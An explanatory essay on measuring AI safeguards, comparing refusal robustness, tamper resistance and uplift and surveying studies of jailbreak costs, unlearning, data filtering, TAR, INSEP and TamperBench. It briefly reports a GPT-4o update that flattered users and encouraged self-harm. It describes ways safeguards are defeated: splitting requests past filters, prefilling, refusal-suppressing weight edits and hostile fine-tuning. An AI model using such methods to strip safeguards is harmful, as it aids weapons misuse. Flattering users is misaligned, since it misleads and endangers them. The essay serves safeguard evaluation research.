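# One Number or Several: Measuring Refusal Robustness, Tamper Resistance and Uplift in AI Safeguards

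## What safeguards do and the three properties being measured

AI safeguards are technical measures that reduce the help an AI model gives to harmful projects, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Language models, which power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions in almost every field, and some of their answers could help with such projects. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that three leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because, after testing their new models, they could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

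Regulators, customers and developers want to know how good AI safeguards are, and they often get a single figure, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses or the price of getting past its defences. Such a figure could measure at least three different properties, roughly defined here. Refusal robustness is how hard it is to get an unmodified model to comply with harmful requests. Tamper resistance is how hard it is to remove the safeguards by altering the model itself. Uplift is how much the model increases a particular person's chance of causing a particular harm.

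### Where the dangerous knowledge comes from

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next piece of text. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a developer runs the model on trillions of word fragments from web pages, books, papers and code, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. As *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out, most of a model's core knowledge enters at this stage, and removing it afterwards is difficult.

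A model can gain dangerous abilities even if its training data contains no weapons manuals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may be enough to make a model better at assisting harmful biology, though the same kind of knowledge helps people who develop vaccines. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a survey of safeguards by an association of AI developers, warns that dangerous abilities can also emerge when a model draws inferences across texts that are each harmless.

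Fine-tuning follows pretraining and turns a text predictor into an assistant through a much shorter course of training on chosen examples. Refusals come mostly from this stage, so what a model can explain and what it refuses to explain have largely separate origins, and someone can change one without much effect on the other.

### The main safeguards

Refusal training is the most familiar safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of declining harmful requests, then trains it towards the answers that people or other AI systems rate more highly. Many developers also collect jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with a request it should refuse, and train the model to refuse those too. Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one exercise that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. A more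 fundamental limit, according to Frontier Model Forum, is that refusal training changes surface behaviour without removing the underlying ability.

Filters are programs separate from the model, often small AI classifiers, that check its inputs and outputs. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who runs one classifier on every incoming request and another on the request and answer together before the user sees the answer. An attacker may still get through by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces or spreading it over several accounts. Filters also block some legitimate requests from scientists.

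Account controls deal with the person instead of the text. The imagined developer checks identities, suspends accounts that keep making suspicious requests, bans those that persist, and reports the worst cases to the authorities. Monitoring an account over weeks can also reveal a pattern that no single request would show.

The remaining two safeguards target the hazardous knowledge itself. In unlearning, the developer trains a finished model further to suppress a hazardous subject while keeping the rest of its knowledge. This costs less than retraining from scratch, but so far it is fragile. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. In data filtering, the developer removes hazardous text from the training data so that the model never sees it. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that this can be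 over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added later. AISI, the AI Security Institute, is the British government body that tests advanced models, and it did this work with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford.

Data filtering also has problems. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the training run's computing power but threw out many harmless documents. Another team found one implementation ineffective on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Filtering seems to work for whole scientific domains but works poorly for simple tendencies such as toxic language. A model that has never learned about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user pastes in the relevant textbook.

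### What an attacker can touch

How much of this protection an attacker faces depends on where the weights are. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it only through an app or a programming interface. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model.

An attacker targeting a hosted model controls the input and very little else. The provider keeps the weights, the filters and the logs. But the input includes more than what a user types. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) lists five layers that an attack can manipulate: the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the record of earlier turns (which an attacker can invent), the request itself, the definitions and results of any software tools the model uses, and follow-up messages.

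Tamper resistance matters mainly for open-weight models, but hosted models have some exposure too. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own data, and *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers can craft such data to get past the provider's checks. Thieves could also copy a hosted model's weights, although no publicly confirmed case was known as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

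An attacker with an open-weight model can change any part of it. *INSEP* (2026), a paper on defending refusal against direct edits of the weights, describes an attacker with full access to the model's internals, effectively unlimited computing time, and no one watching. The safeguards perform very differently under those conditions.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a hosted model | Once the weights are public |
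|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | In the weights | Active, but open to jailbreaks | Comes with the download; often easy to reverse |
| Input and output filters | Around the model | Run on every request | The user can switch them off |
| Account controls | In the provider's service | Identity checks, monitoring, bans | Gone |
| Unlearning | In the weights | Active, and users cannot retrain it unless the provider allows fine-tuning | Comes with the download; reversible with little data |
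| Filtering of training data | In what the weights lack | Active | The most durable; an attacker has to supply the missing knowledge |

Safeguards hardly hindered the testers in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two strong open-weight models of 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again a few times.

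Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are downloaded over three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues.

It is less clear how many people can exploit this. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk at the frontier to lie mostly with well-resourced actors. They also note that one person who removes the safeguards can share the altered copy with everyone else. The barrier therefore seems much less reassuring, at least when it comes to people who can afford to run the model. Ordinary fine-tuning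 on harmless data can also erode refusals by accident.

### Refusal robustness

An evaluation can examine a bare model, a configured system, a set of safeguards, or the change in what people achieve with AI access. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026), a project on biological evaluations, separates these because each kind of result supports different conclusions. Refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift do not all belong to the same category.

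Refusal robustness is how hard it is to make an unmodified model comply with harmful requests it should refuse, using only the model's inputs. A threat model describes who the attacker is, what access and budget they have, and what they want. Here, the attacker is a person with ordinary access who writes prompts. For a hosted product, the score normally covers the model and its filters together, since the attacker faces both.

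One unit is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = harmful requests fulfilled ÷ harmful requests attempted

A lower rate means a more robust model. Each rate is specific to one set of requests and one method of attack, so the same model can have a rate near zero against crude prompts and a high rate against well-crafted prompts.

The other unit is the cost of finding a first reliable jailbreak. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, estimated this cost for four hosted models. They broke public jailbreaks into 67 building blocks and recombined these into 1,000 random attacks and 500 assembled by experts. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains (chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; cyber). In the simplest version of the calculation, if each attempt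 costs *c* dollars and a fraction *p* of attacks are universal, someone searching at random will spend about *c*/*p* dollars on average to find the first universal attack. The published estimates also include corrections, such as one for attacks that largely duplicate one another.

Of the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, giving estimated costs of about $58 and $278, respectively. None were universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A thousand failures in a row are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about three in a thousand, so the calculation gives only a lower bound of roughly $14,000 for these two models.

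These prices depend heavily on who is attacking. With expert assembly, 385 of 500 attacks (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 6% with random assembly. Prices also depend on the domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of the work, gives $24 as the price for Grok 4.5 in cyber alone. In biology, experts found ten universal jailbreaks for the previous model, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5. In every other domain, Grok 4.5 had a comparable or greater number than Grok 4.3.

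Even the definition of success varies. Clymer and colleagues call a jailbreak universal only if it yields the same answers that unrestricted access would. This is a stricter test than a 75% success rate, so the same model would cost more to break under it. They also prefer a curve to a single cost figure, with one curve for each member of their testing team showing how many harmful requests that person had got the model to fulfill after a given number of hours. A cost to first jailbreak is roughly one point on such a curve.

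### Tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a model's safeguards by changing its weights or internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer) while keeping the model useful. Here the attacker holds the weights, or has some other way to alter them. Written as a formula:

tamper resistance = the lowest cost of any modification after which harmful compliance is at least *h* and general capability is at least (1 − *d*) of what it was

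The developer or evaluator has to choose both *h*, the level of harmful compliance that counts as a broken safeguard, and *d*, the loss of usefulness an attacker would accept. Hossain and colleagues set *d* at a 10% relative drop on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that without a limit, some attacks produce a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its competence. Such a model would score as very dangerous even though it might be of little use.

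Earlier studies of defences against weight edits often relied on a single harm score, and *INSEP* criticises such scores for counting evasive, off-topic and incoherent replies as safe. A defence that leaves a model incoherent after an attack could score as well as one that leaves it refusing harmful requests. Incoherence may be acceptable for security, but evaluators need to measure coherence and capability alongside harm to distinguish it from refusal.

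The unit for measuring tamper resistance is less settled than the one for refusal robustness. Researchers have counted training steps, training examples, computing power and human effort, and Casper and colleagues list the lack of an agreed measure among the field's open problems. The choice of unit can make a defence look stronger than it is. For example, a model may withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning that take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear whether obtaining the right training data is a more serious obstacle.

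Hossain and colleagues reverse the formula by fixing the effort at 40 trials of different settings for each combination of attack and model. They then report the highest harmfulness score an attacker reaches within the limit on lost capability. This is easier to run than a search for the lowest cost. The score runs from 0 to 1, where higher is worse, and converting it into dollars would require further experiments.

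"Undoing a safeguard" can also mean two different tasks, one of which takes more work. To undo refusal training, an attacker only has to change the model's behaviour, but if the developer filtered the training data, the attacker has to teach the model information it wasn't trained on.

### Uplift

Uplift is the increase in a specified person's chance of completing a specified harmful task with the model, compared with the other resources that person has:

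*U* = P(success with the model) − P(success without it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a beginner would complete some step towards a weapon 2% of the time with a search engine and textbooks, and 10% of the time with a model as well. The model's uplift is eight percentage points for the beginner, but three for an expert who goes from 60% to 63% with the same model. A model's uplift can only be stated for a particular person, task, length of time and set of alternatives.

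Researchers can measure uplift directly on harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where novices worked on five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, one group with language models and the other with only the internet. Studies define "novice" differently. The novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of tasks done at a computer, included ten people from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific or technical background who could program. Clymer and colleagues use a narrower definition in their worked example: someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

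Uplift depends as much on the baseline as on the person. If the beginner above already had another model that raised the chance of success to 9%, the new model would add only one percentage point, even though the model itself was the same. In policy discussions, this added risk is called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of small increases can add up to a large one, so a developer who compares each release only with the previous one could report negligible uplift every time while the total grew.

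Raw capability and willingness are often mistaken for uplift. Raw capability is what a model can do at its best without restrictions, and evaluators usually test it with exams in the relevant subject. Willingness is how often the model answers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates whether a model can supply certain information from whether that information helps a malicious actor. If a model is expert in virology but refuses every dangerous question, a person who cannot get round the refusals gains little. A willing model with poor knowledge may waste the user's time, and *U* can even fall below zero. A third model may answer readily and correctly but add little, because any search engine would have found the same information.

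Uplift also depends on whether the person uses the model with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues estimate risk first for a version without safeguards and then for the protected one, where the time a user spends getting past the safeguards counts against the time the model saves. Researchers who report an uplift figure therefore have to state which version the participants used.

When refusal robustness and tamper resistance are measured as costs to the attacker, high values are good, whereas high uplift is bad. The scales also differ, since a cost in dollars has no upper limit and *U* lies between −1 and 1.

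### One score, several scores, and dominance

Similarly, someone buying a rucksack wants more capacity and rain resistance but less weight.

| Rucksack | Capacity | Hours of rain before it leaks | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 litres | 3 | 1.5 kg |
| B | 35 litres | 2 | 1.8 kg |
| C | 60 litres | 1 | 1.2 kg |

Each row is a profile, a set of separate scores with one for each property. A magazine that gave rucksack A "82 out of 100" would be using a scalar measure, a single number meant to represent overall quality.

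Rucksack A beats B on all three counts, so it dominates B. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Any sensible formula will rank A above B, however much importance it gives to waterproofing or capacity. Neither A nor C dominates the other. A walker in Scotland will probably want A, and someone packing for two weeks in Spain will want C, so a magazine that ranks one above the other has chosen for the reader which trip to plan for.

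The same holds for AI models once the sign of uplift is reversed. If one model is harder to jailbreak, harder to tamper with and less useful to the attacker in question, combining these properties into a single score cannot distort the ranking. The score still may not show how large the gap is, or whether either model is safe enough. If one model is harder to jailbreak and the other is harder to tamper with, the ranking depends on how the score combines the properties.

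### Why a score needs a requirement

AISI's general advice on testing safeguards, UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, gives developers five steps:

1. State the requirement. A rule that users may not carry out cyberattacks with the model becomes a claim that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so, ideally with the threat actors and assumptions written down.
2. Set out the safeguards. Some stop a user from drawing harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep threat actors away from it altogether, and some maintain the others over time.
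3. Gather evidence that they suffice, from attack exercises and automated tests among other sources, and have outsiders produce or review some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim in step 1.

A score appears only at the third step, and it means little without the first. FAR.AI's floor of $14,000 is ample if the requirement is that casual users should not stumble on a working jailbreak. If the requirement is to stop the novice described by Clymer and colleagues, who may have nearly $30,000, the test does not settle whether the safeguard is strong enough, because the true price could be $15,000 or far more than anyone could afford. The dollar figure also describes an attacker who uses FAR.AI's own tools, as the *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* summary makes clear, and does not predict a market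 price. The cost of a jailbreak hardly matters to someone who has the weights, because they can remove the refusals directly. AISI's principles do not cover protection against theft of the weights, so a hosted model could satisfy all five steps without anyone measuring its tamper resistance.

The requirement can differ even for one model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report on each major deployment separately, since the same model may come with different safeguards for different customers and platforms. The paper finds that there is currently no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. It also sketches how evaluators might combine results from different parts of a deployment into composite "safeguard levels", which would show whether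 the protection is adequate against a given kind of attacker. For someone deciding whether to release a model, a level is easier to act on than separate measurements in dollars, training steps and percentage points. This raises the question of when one number can stand in for refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift.

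## Refusal robustness and tamper resistance: how far one predicts the other

One number could summarize several properties if they rose and fell together. Refusal robustness and tamper resistance are the pair most likely to do so, since both describe how well a model withholds the same dangerous knowledge.

Developers often test only refusal robustness or only tamper resistance, so it would be convenient if one predicted the other. Casper and colleagues found no tampering tests in the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models. They know of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from hostile fine-tuning before release. For the rest, anyone who wants to know how long the safeguards will last has to guess from how well the model refuses.

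Refusal robustness and tamper resistance should be linked, because refusal training and unlearning mostly leave dangerous knowledge in the weights, and jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning are two ways of reaching it. Both attacks should work if the knowledge is barely hidden and fail if it is gone.

There is also good reason to expect a gap between refusal robustness and tamper resistance. A jailbreak has to get past the model's existing tendency to refuse, whereas fine-tuning changes that tendency. A model that resists every jailbreak may therefore offer little protection against an attacker who can fine-tune it.

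### The same models under both kinds of attack

The most direct evidence comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025). They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published by another team, for a total of 65 models.

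They then tried eleven attacks on every model. Five used only the input. Four of these searched automatically for text that would help the attack, and the fifth was a handwritten prompt. The other six tampered with the model. Two disturbed its internal activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it.

WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge, served as a proxy for knowledge useful in weapons work. The original model scored 0.70, and guessing gives about 0.25. The closer an attack brings an unlearned model's score back to 0.70, the more successful it is. The table shows the best version from each method. The conversation quality scores come from MT-Bench, a test with long written answers.

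| Method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| RMU + LAT | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
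| GradDiff | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting trains a model to send its internal activity somewhere unrelated when it encounters hazardous topics. It removed 0.44 of the original accuracy. The best input attack recovered 0.02 of that (about 5%), so a tester who used only prompts would have reported a nearly perfect defence. The best tampering attack recovered 0.40 (about 90%).

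The knowledge also came back quickly. For six of the eight methods, a single training step raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points. That step used ordinary biology papers that excluded the hazardous ones, so it is very unlikely to have taught the model the missing facts. The fine-tuning attacks needed a few dozen steps at most, while the automated prompt searches ran the model between 630 and more than 25,000 times.

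TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is the exception. It held at 0.29 against prompts and 0.36 against tampering. But its conversation score fell from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that the model often struggled to write fluently. They combine both effects in an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (hazardous accuracy lost − general usefulness lost) ÷ (0.70 − 0.25)

General usefulness is a weighted average of three tests, with conversation counting for half. Representation rerouting lowered accuracy on hazardous topics by 0.44 and usefulness by 0.01, for a score of 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, for a score of 0.09. A team that relied on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure usefulness would have missed most of TAR's damage, because the MMLU score fell only from 0.64 to 0.54.

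Six methods remain after leaving out TAR and GradDiff, which also lost its fluency. Representation rerouting is the best of the six against prompts and the second worst against tampering. RMU is fourth against prompts and first against tampering. Neither is better against both, so ranking them overall requires deciding which attack matters more. RMU does beat ELM under both kinds of attack. Overall, though, a method's rank against prompts is almost no guide to its rank against tampering. With only six methods, and some differences of only a point or two, I would conclude only that there is no obvious relationship.

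### What a tampering test predicts

Che and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. They recorded the rises in accuracy in a grid, with a row for each of the 65 models and a column for each of the 11 attacks, and gave more weight to models with better unlearning scores. They then used principal component analysis to find out how many separate patterns the grid contained.

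Suppose 65 pupils sit 11 exams. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the marks that captures as much of the differences between pupils as possible, and each later component captures as much as possible of what remains. The first component will capture most of the differences if pupils who do well in one exam do well in all of them, but it will leave a lot unexplained if verbal and mathematical ability vary separately.

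Across the 65 models, three components explained 89% of the variation in the results of the 11 attacks. This overlap supports the idea that the attacks target the same suppressed knowledge. But the attacks still differ along more than one dimension, and the largest component mainly separates the two hostile kinds of fine-tuning from the rest. Milder tampering, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, behaved much more like prompting. The pattern may also look tidier than it is, because the sample consists largely of successive versions of eight methods applied to one original model.

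Success rates for the five input attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97), so a model's result against one input attack is a good predictor of its results against the others. Success rates for tampering attacks correlated less strongly, both with one another and with those for input attacks.

Tampering results did add some information about how well a model resists input attacks. Che and colleagues predicted a model's worst result under input attacks from its results under four other attacks. The correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. Including them did not consistently improve predictions of the model's average result.

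On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks. UK AISI then supplied an input attack that the people building the defences had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. A developer worried about jailbreaks that don't exist yet could fine-tune a copy of the model and treat the knowledge recovered as a cautious estimate of the most a jailbreak could recover.

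Tampering results give a rough upper bound on what prompts can recover. If tampering recovers little, prompts will probably recover little too, but if tampering recovers a lot, prompts might recover a lot or almost nothing. After tampering, the original model and the one with representation rerouting score 0.71 and 0.66, a gap of five points. Under the best prompt, they score 0.75 and 0.28, a gap of 47 points. Anyone who judged the safeguard by the tampering test alone would think it was nearly worthless, even on a hosted model whose users can only write prompts.

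The bound is also rarely reassuring at present. Tampering recovered most of the lost knowledge in every case where the method had left the model fluent, so for those models a developer learns only that the harm from prompting could be anywhere from very small to very great.

### Models trained to refuse

Unlearning is only one kind of safeguard, so Che and colleagues repeated the exercise with nine published variants of the same Llama model. Eight had refusal training of some kind, and the ninth was an "uncensored" version that complied with any request. This time they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests.

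Three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack counted positively towards the first, so models weak against one attack tended to be weak against the rest. Nine models can differ from their average in at most eight independent ways, so three components had much less to explain here than in the unlearning result, and the 96% is not clearly better evidence for a single number. The uncensored model may also have created part of the pattern, because no attack can do much to a model that already complies.

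The direct comparison showed no clear correlation between tampering and input attacks, which is unsurprising with nine data points. Fine-tuning did better than the five input attacks on every model except the uncensored one. Its results correlated well with those of Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack from Haize Labs, but it did not generally beat Cascade and so was not an upper limit on that attack's success. In principle, someone who holds the weights can also write prompts, so the best attack with the weights can never be worse than the best attack without them, but a particular fine-tuning test can still be weaker than a particular jailbreak.

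Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) offer a cleaner comparison in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the paper that introduced TAR. They fine-tuned several models in five ways and measured how often jailbreaks succeeded afterward. The average success rate was 72.5% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its ordinary refusal training and 84.8% for the same model with representation rerouting, which is designed to resist jailbreaks. R2D2, which was also hardened against jailbreaks but started from a different base model, reached 78.3%. All of them had resisted jailbreaks before the tampering. The extra hardening for refusal robustness added no tamper resistance, and TAR itself, at 63.9%, was only somewhat better.

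### The dispute over TAR

TAR was an attempt to train for tamper resistance directly. During training, the developers repeatedly simulate a fine-tuning attack on the model and adjust the weights to make the attack fail. The first version of the paper, from 2024, reported that hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed through up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests with 28 simulated adversaries.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of those attacks on the published model with the original code, five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. Before the attacks, the model scored about 25% on WMDP-Bio, the score expected from guessing. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best of the five attempts exceeded 60%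 for each attack, close to the undefended model's score. RepNoise, another defence, failed in much the same way.

Qi and colleagues also objected to how the TAR paper presented its results. Its main table averaged results over all 28 adversaries, 20 of which were variations on one approach, even though an attacker needs only one attack that works.

The testers also found that fine-tuning on harmless biology text restored most of TAR's hazardous knowledge, so the model had never lost it. The first published version revealed much of this knowledge even without tampering. When the testers changed the formatting around each question and read the model's full written answers, accuracy rose from 25% to over 45%. TAR was designed to survive changes to the weights but failed against a trivial change to the input, which is the reverse of representation rerouting. A second version fixed that weakness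 but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions. TAR also answered some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted much of this and revised their paper. They traced the formatting problem to hazardous text in the supposedly harmless part of their training data. The rest came from a software fault that made their tests reuse data orderings already used in training. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to attacks of hundreds of steps, based on 26 adversaries with three runs of each. On biology, accuracy after an attack averages 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. They acknowledge that results vary when attacks run to 1,000 steps.

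The defence gave some protection, but much less than the first version of the paper suggested. Even thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, so the remaining protection probably would not stop a determined attacker. Qi and colleagues suggest stating such claims the way makers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and the rating does not cover other tools or longer attempts.

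### Where defences stand in 2026

Tse and colleagues describe tamper-resistant training as promising but still hard to make robust, and report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because studies still differed too much in their attacks and measures to be compared.

Tamper resistance may itself be several properties, which is part of the difficulty. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM without fine-tuning. SEAM aims to make a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. On one set of harmful requests, a version of Llama with SEAM complied 2% of the time before any attack and 73% after a direct edit to the weights that suppresses refusal. For TAR, the figures were 5% and 26%. The TAR results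 are less certain, because on another set of requests the paper gives 33% in one table and 77% in another for what appears to be the same test.

Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. Prefilling doesn't change the weights, so it is closer to a jailbreak, and it raised compliance only to 6% for SEAM and 9% for TAR. Resistance to fine-tuning therefore did not predict resistance to another form of tampering, while the prompt-like attack had little effect. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, also argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can use attacks that need far fewer resources.

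The widest comparison of defences against direct weight edits is *INSEP*, published in November 2026 by researchers at J.P. Morgan. It covers seven defences, five attacks and eight base models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit the weights and the fifth is prefilling. The researchers' own defence, also called INSEP, makes harmful and harmless requests look more alike inside the model, which makes the refusal mechanism harder for editing tools to locate. Extra training terms preserve the model's normal refusals and answers.

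Results for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the base models, show how much refusal robustness and tamper resistance can differ. Harm is scored from 0 to 1, and lower is better.

| Defence | Harm under prefilling | Harm under an automated weight edit | Average harm, all five attacks | Share of answers that address the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.101 | 0.847 | 0.504 | 0.987 |
| LAT | 0.002 | 0.862 | 0.355 | 0.833 |
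| ART | 0.302 | 0.598 | 0.351 | 0.966 |
| AMRA | 0.117 | 0.048 | 0.063 | 0.527 |
| INSEP | 0.022 | 0.171 | 0.075 | 0.995 |

LAT, which trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations, almost eliminated harm under prefilling but gave no protection against the automated weight edit. ART, which Kuo and colleagues proposed as a remedy for direct edits, helped against the edit but made prefilling three times as harmful. Average harm is nearly identical under the two defences, so the averages alone don't show that they protect against different attacks.

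INSEP improved on the undefended model in both refusal robustness and tamper resistance, so the two do not have to trade off. But the researchers got both by training for both, with a separate term for prefilling that had no equivalent in the competing defences.

AMRA had the lowest average harm of all, but only about half of its answers addressed the question. To stop a broken model from winning, the paper ranks defences by a composite:

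composite = (1 − average harm) × lowest of three behaviour scores × share of MMLU accuracy retained

The behaviour scores are coherence, directness, and the share of harmless requests the model does not refuse. For INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B, the product is roughly 0.925 × 0.936 × 1, or 0.87, and for AMRA it is about 0.42. Across the eight base models, INSEP averaged 0.799, the next best defence 0.563, and the undefended models 0.469. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one base model.

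These are strong results for a narrow threat. The researchers tested neither harmful fine-tuning, which undid most of the methods in Che and colleagues' study, nor an attacker who adapts to the defended model. Their attack prompts also largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. TAR's history suggests waiting for another team to try to break INSEP before relying on these results.

The base model matters as well as the defence. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, a study from a security company, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied one kind of weight edit to 24 open models. Refusals fell by 38.9 percentage points in Qwen3-8B but by only 1.4 in the larger Qwen3-14B, and in general size did not predict the outcome. The paper acknowledges that other tools do work on some of the models that seemed resistant. In the *INSEP* comparison, undefended Qwen3-14B had the second-lowest composite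 score of the eight base models. The measures differ, but resisting one kind of edit is not enough to call that model tamper-resistant.

Even filtering training data, the most durable safeguard so far, is now in dispute. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) reexamined Deep Ignorance, a set of models built to test filtering. They first prove that the amount of hazardous information in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow recovery under fine-tuning. Different weights can produce the same model, just as 6 × 4 and 12 × 2 give the same product, and fine-tuning may proceed faster from some weights than from others.

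They then rescaled some of the filtered model's weights without changing its behaviour and fine-tuned it on hazardous-biology questions. After 293 updates, it answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance. That seems too strong, because on questions outside the training set, which test knowledge better, the rescaled model reached 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. With three runs of each, that gap could be noise, or filtering could still be providing some protection. The attack was also short compared with the thousands of steps used in tests behind earlier claims about filtering.

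The experiment in the other direction is more convincing. Rescaling the unfiltered model did not change its response to any prompt, so its refusal robustness could not have changed. But the fine-tuning attack then needed 225 updates, up from 125, to reach 60% accuracy on the training questions. An attacker could reverse the rescaling with almost no effort, so the model was hardly safer, but a tester using a fixed attack would still have recorded a large gain in tamper resistance that no amount of prompting could have revealed or predicted.

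## What an attacker gains once refusal has been removed

Most tampering tests measure how often an altered model answers harmful requests, but an attacker also needs those answers to work. A model that answers everything can still get the biology wrong. Showing that the altered model is dangerous therefore requires evidence that its answers would work, as well as evidence that its refusals can be removed.

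### Stripping refusals from 21 models

The broadest evidence on removing refusals comes from TamperBench, in which Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had hardened. Of the nine attacks, six fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and two fine-tuned it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. The ninth changed the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing its weights.

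The researchers ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, varying settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. This produced about 6,700 altered models in total. From each pairing they kept the most harmful model within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. The ninth attack needed too much compute for a search, so they ran it with one fixed configuration, which may make it look weaker than it is.

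An AI grader judged whether each answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was, and combined these judgments into a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. Every model exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. In shorter trials, a model with 32 billion parameters reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

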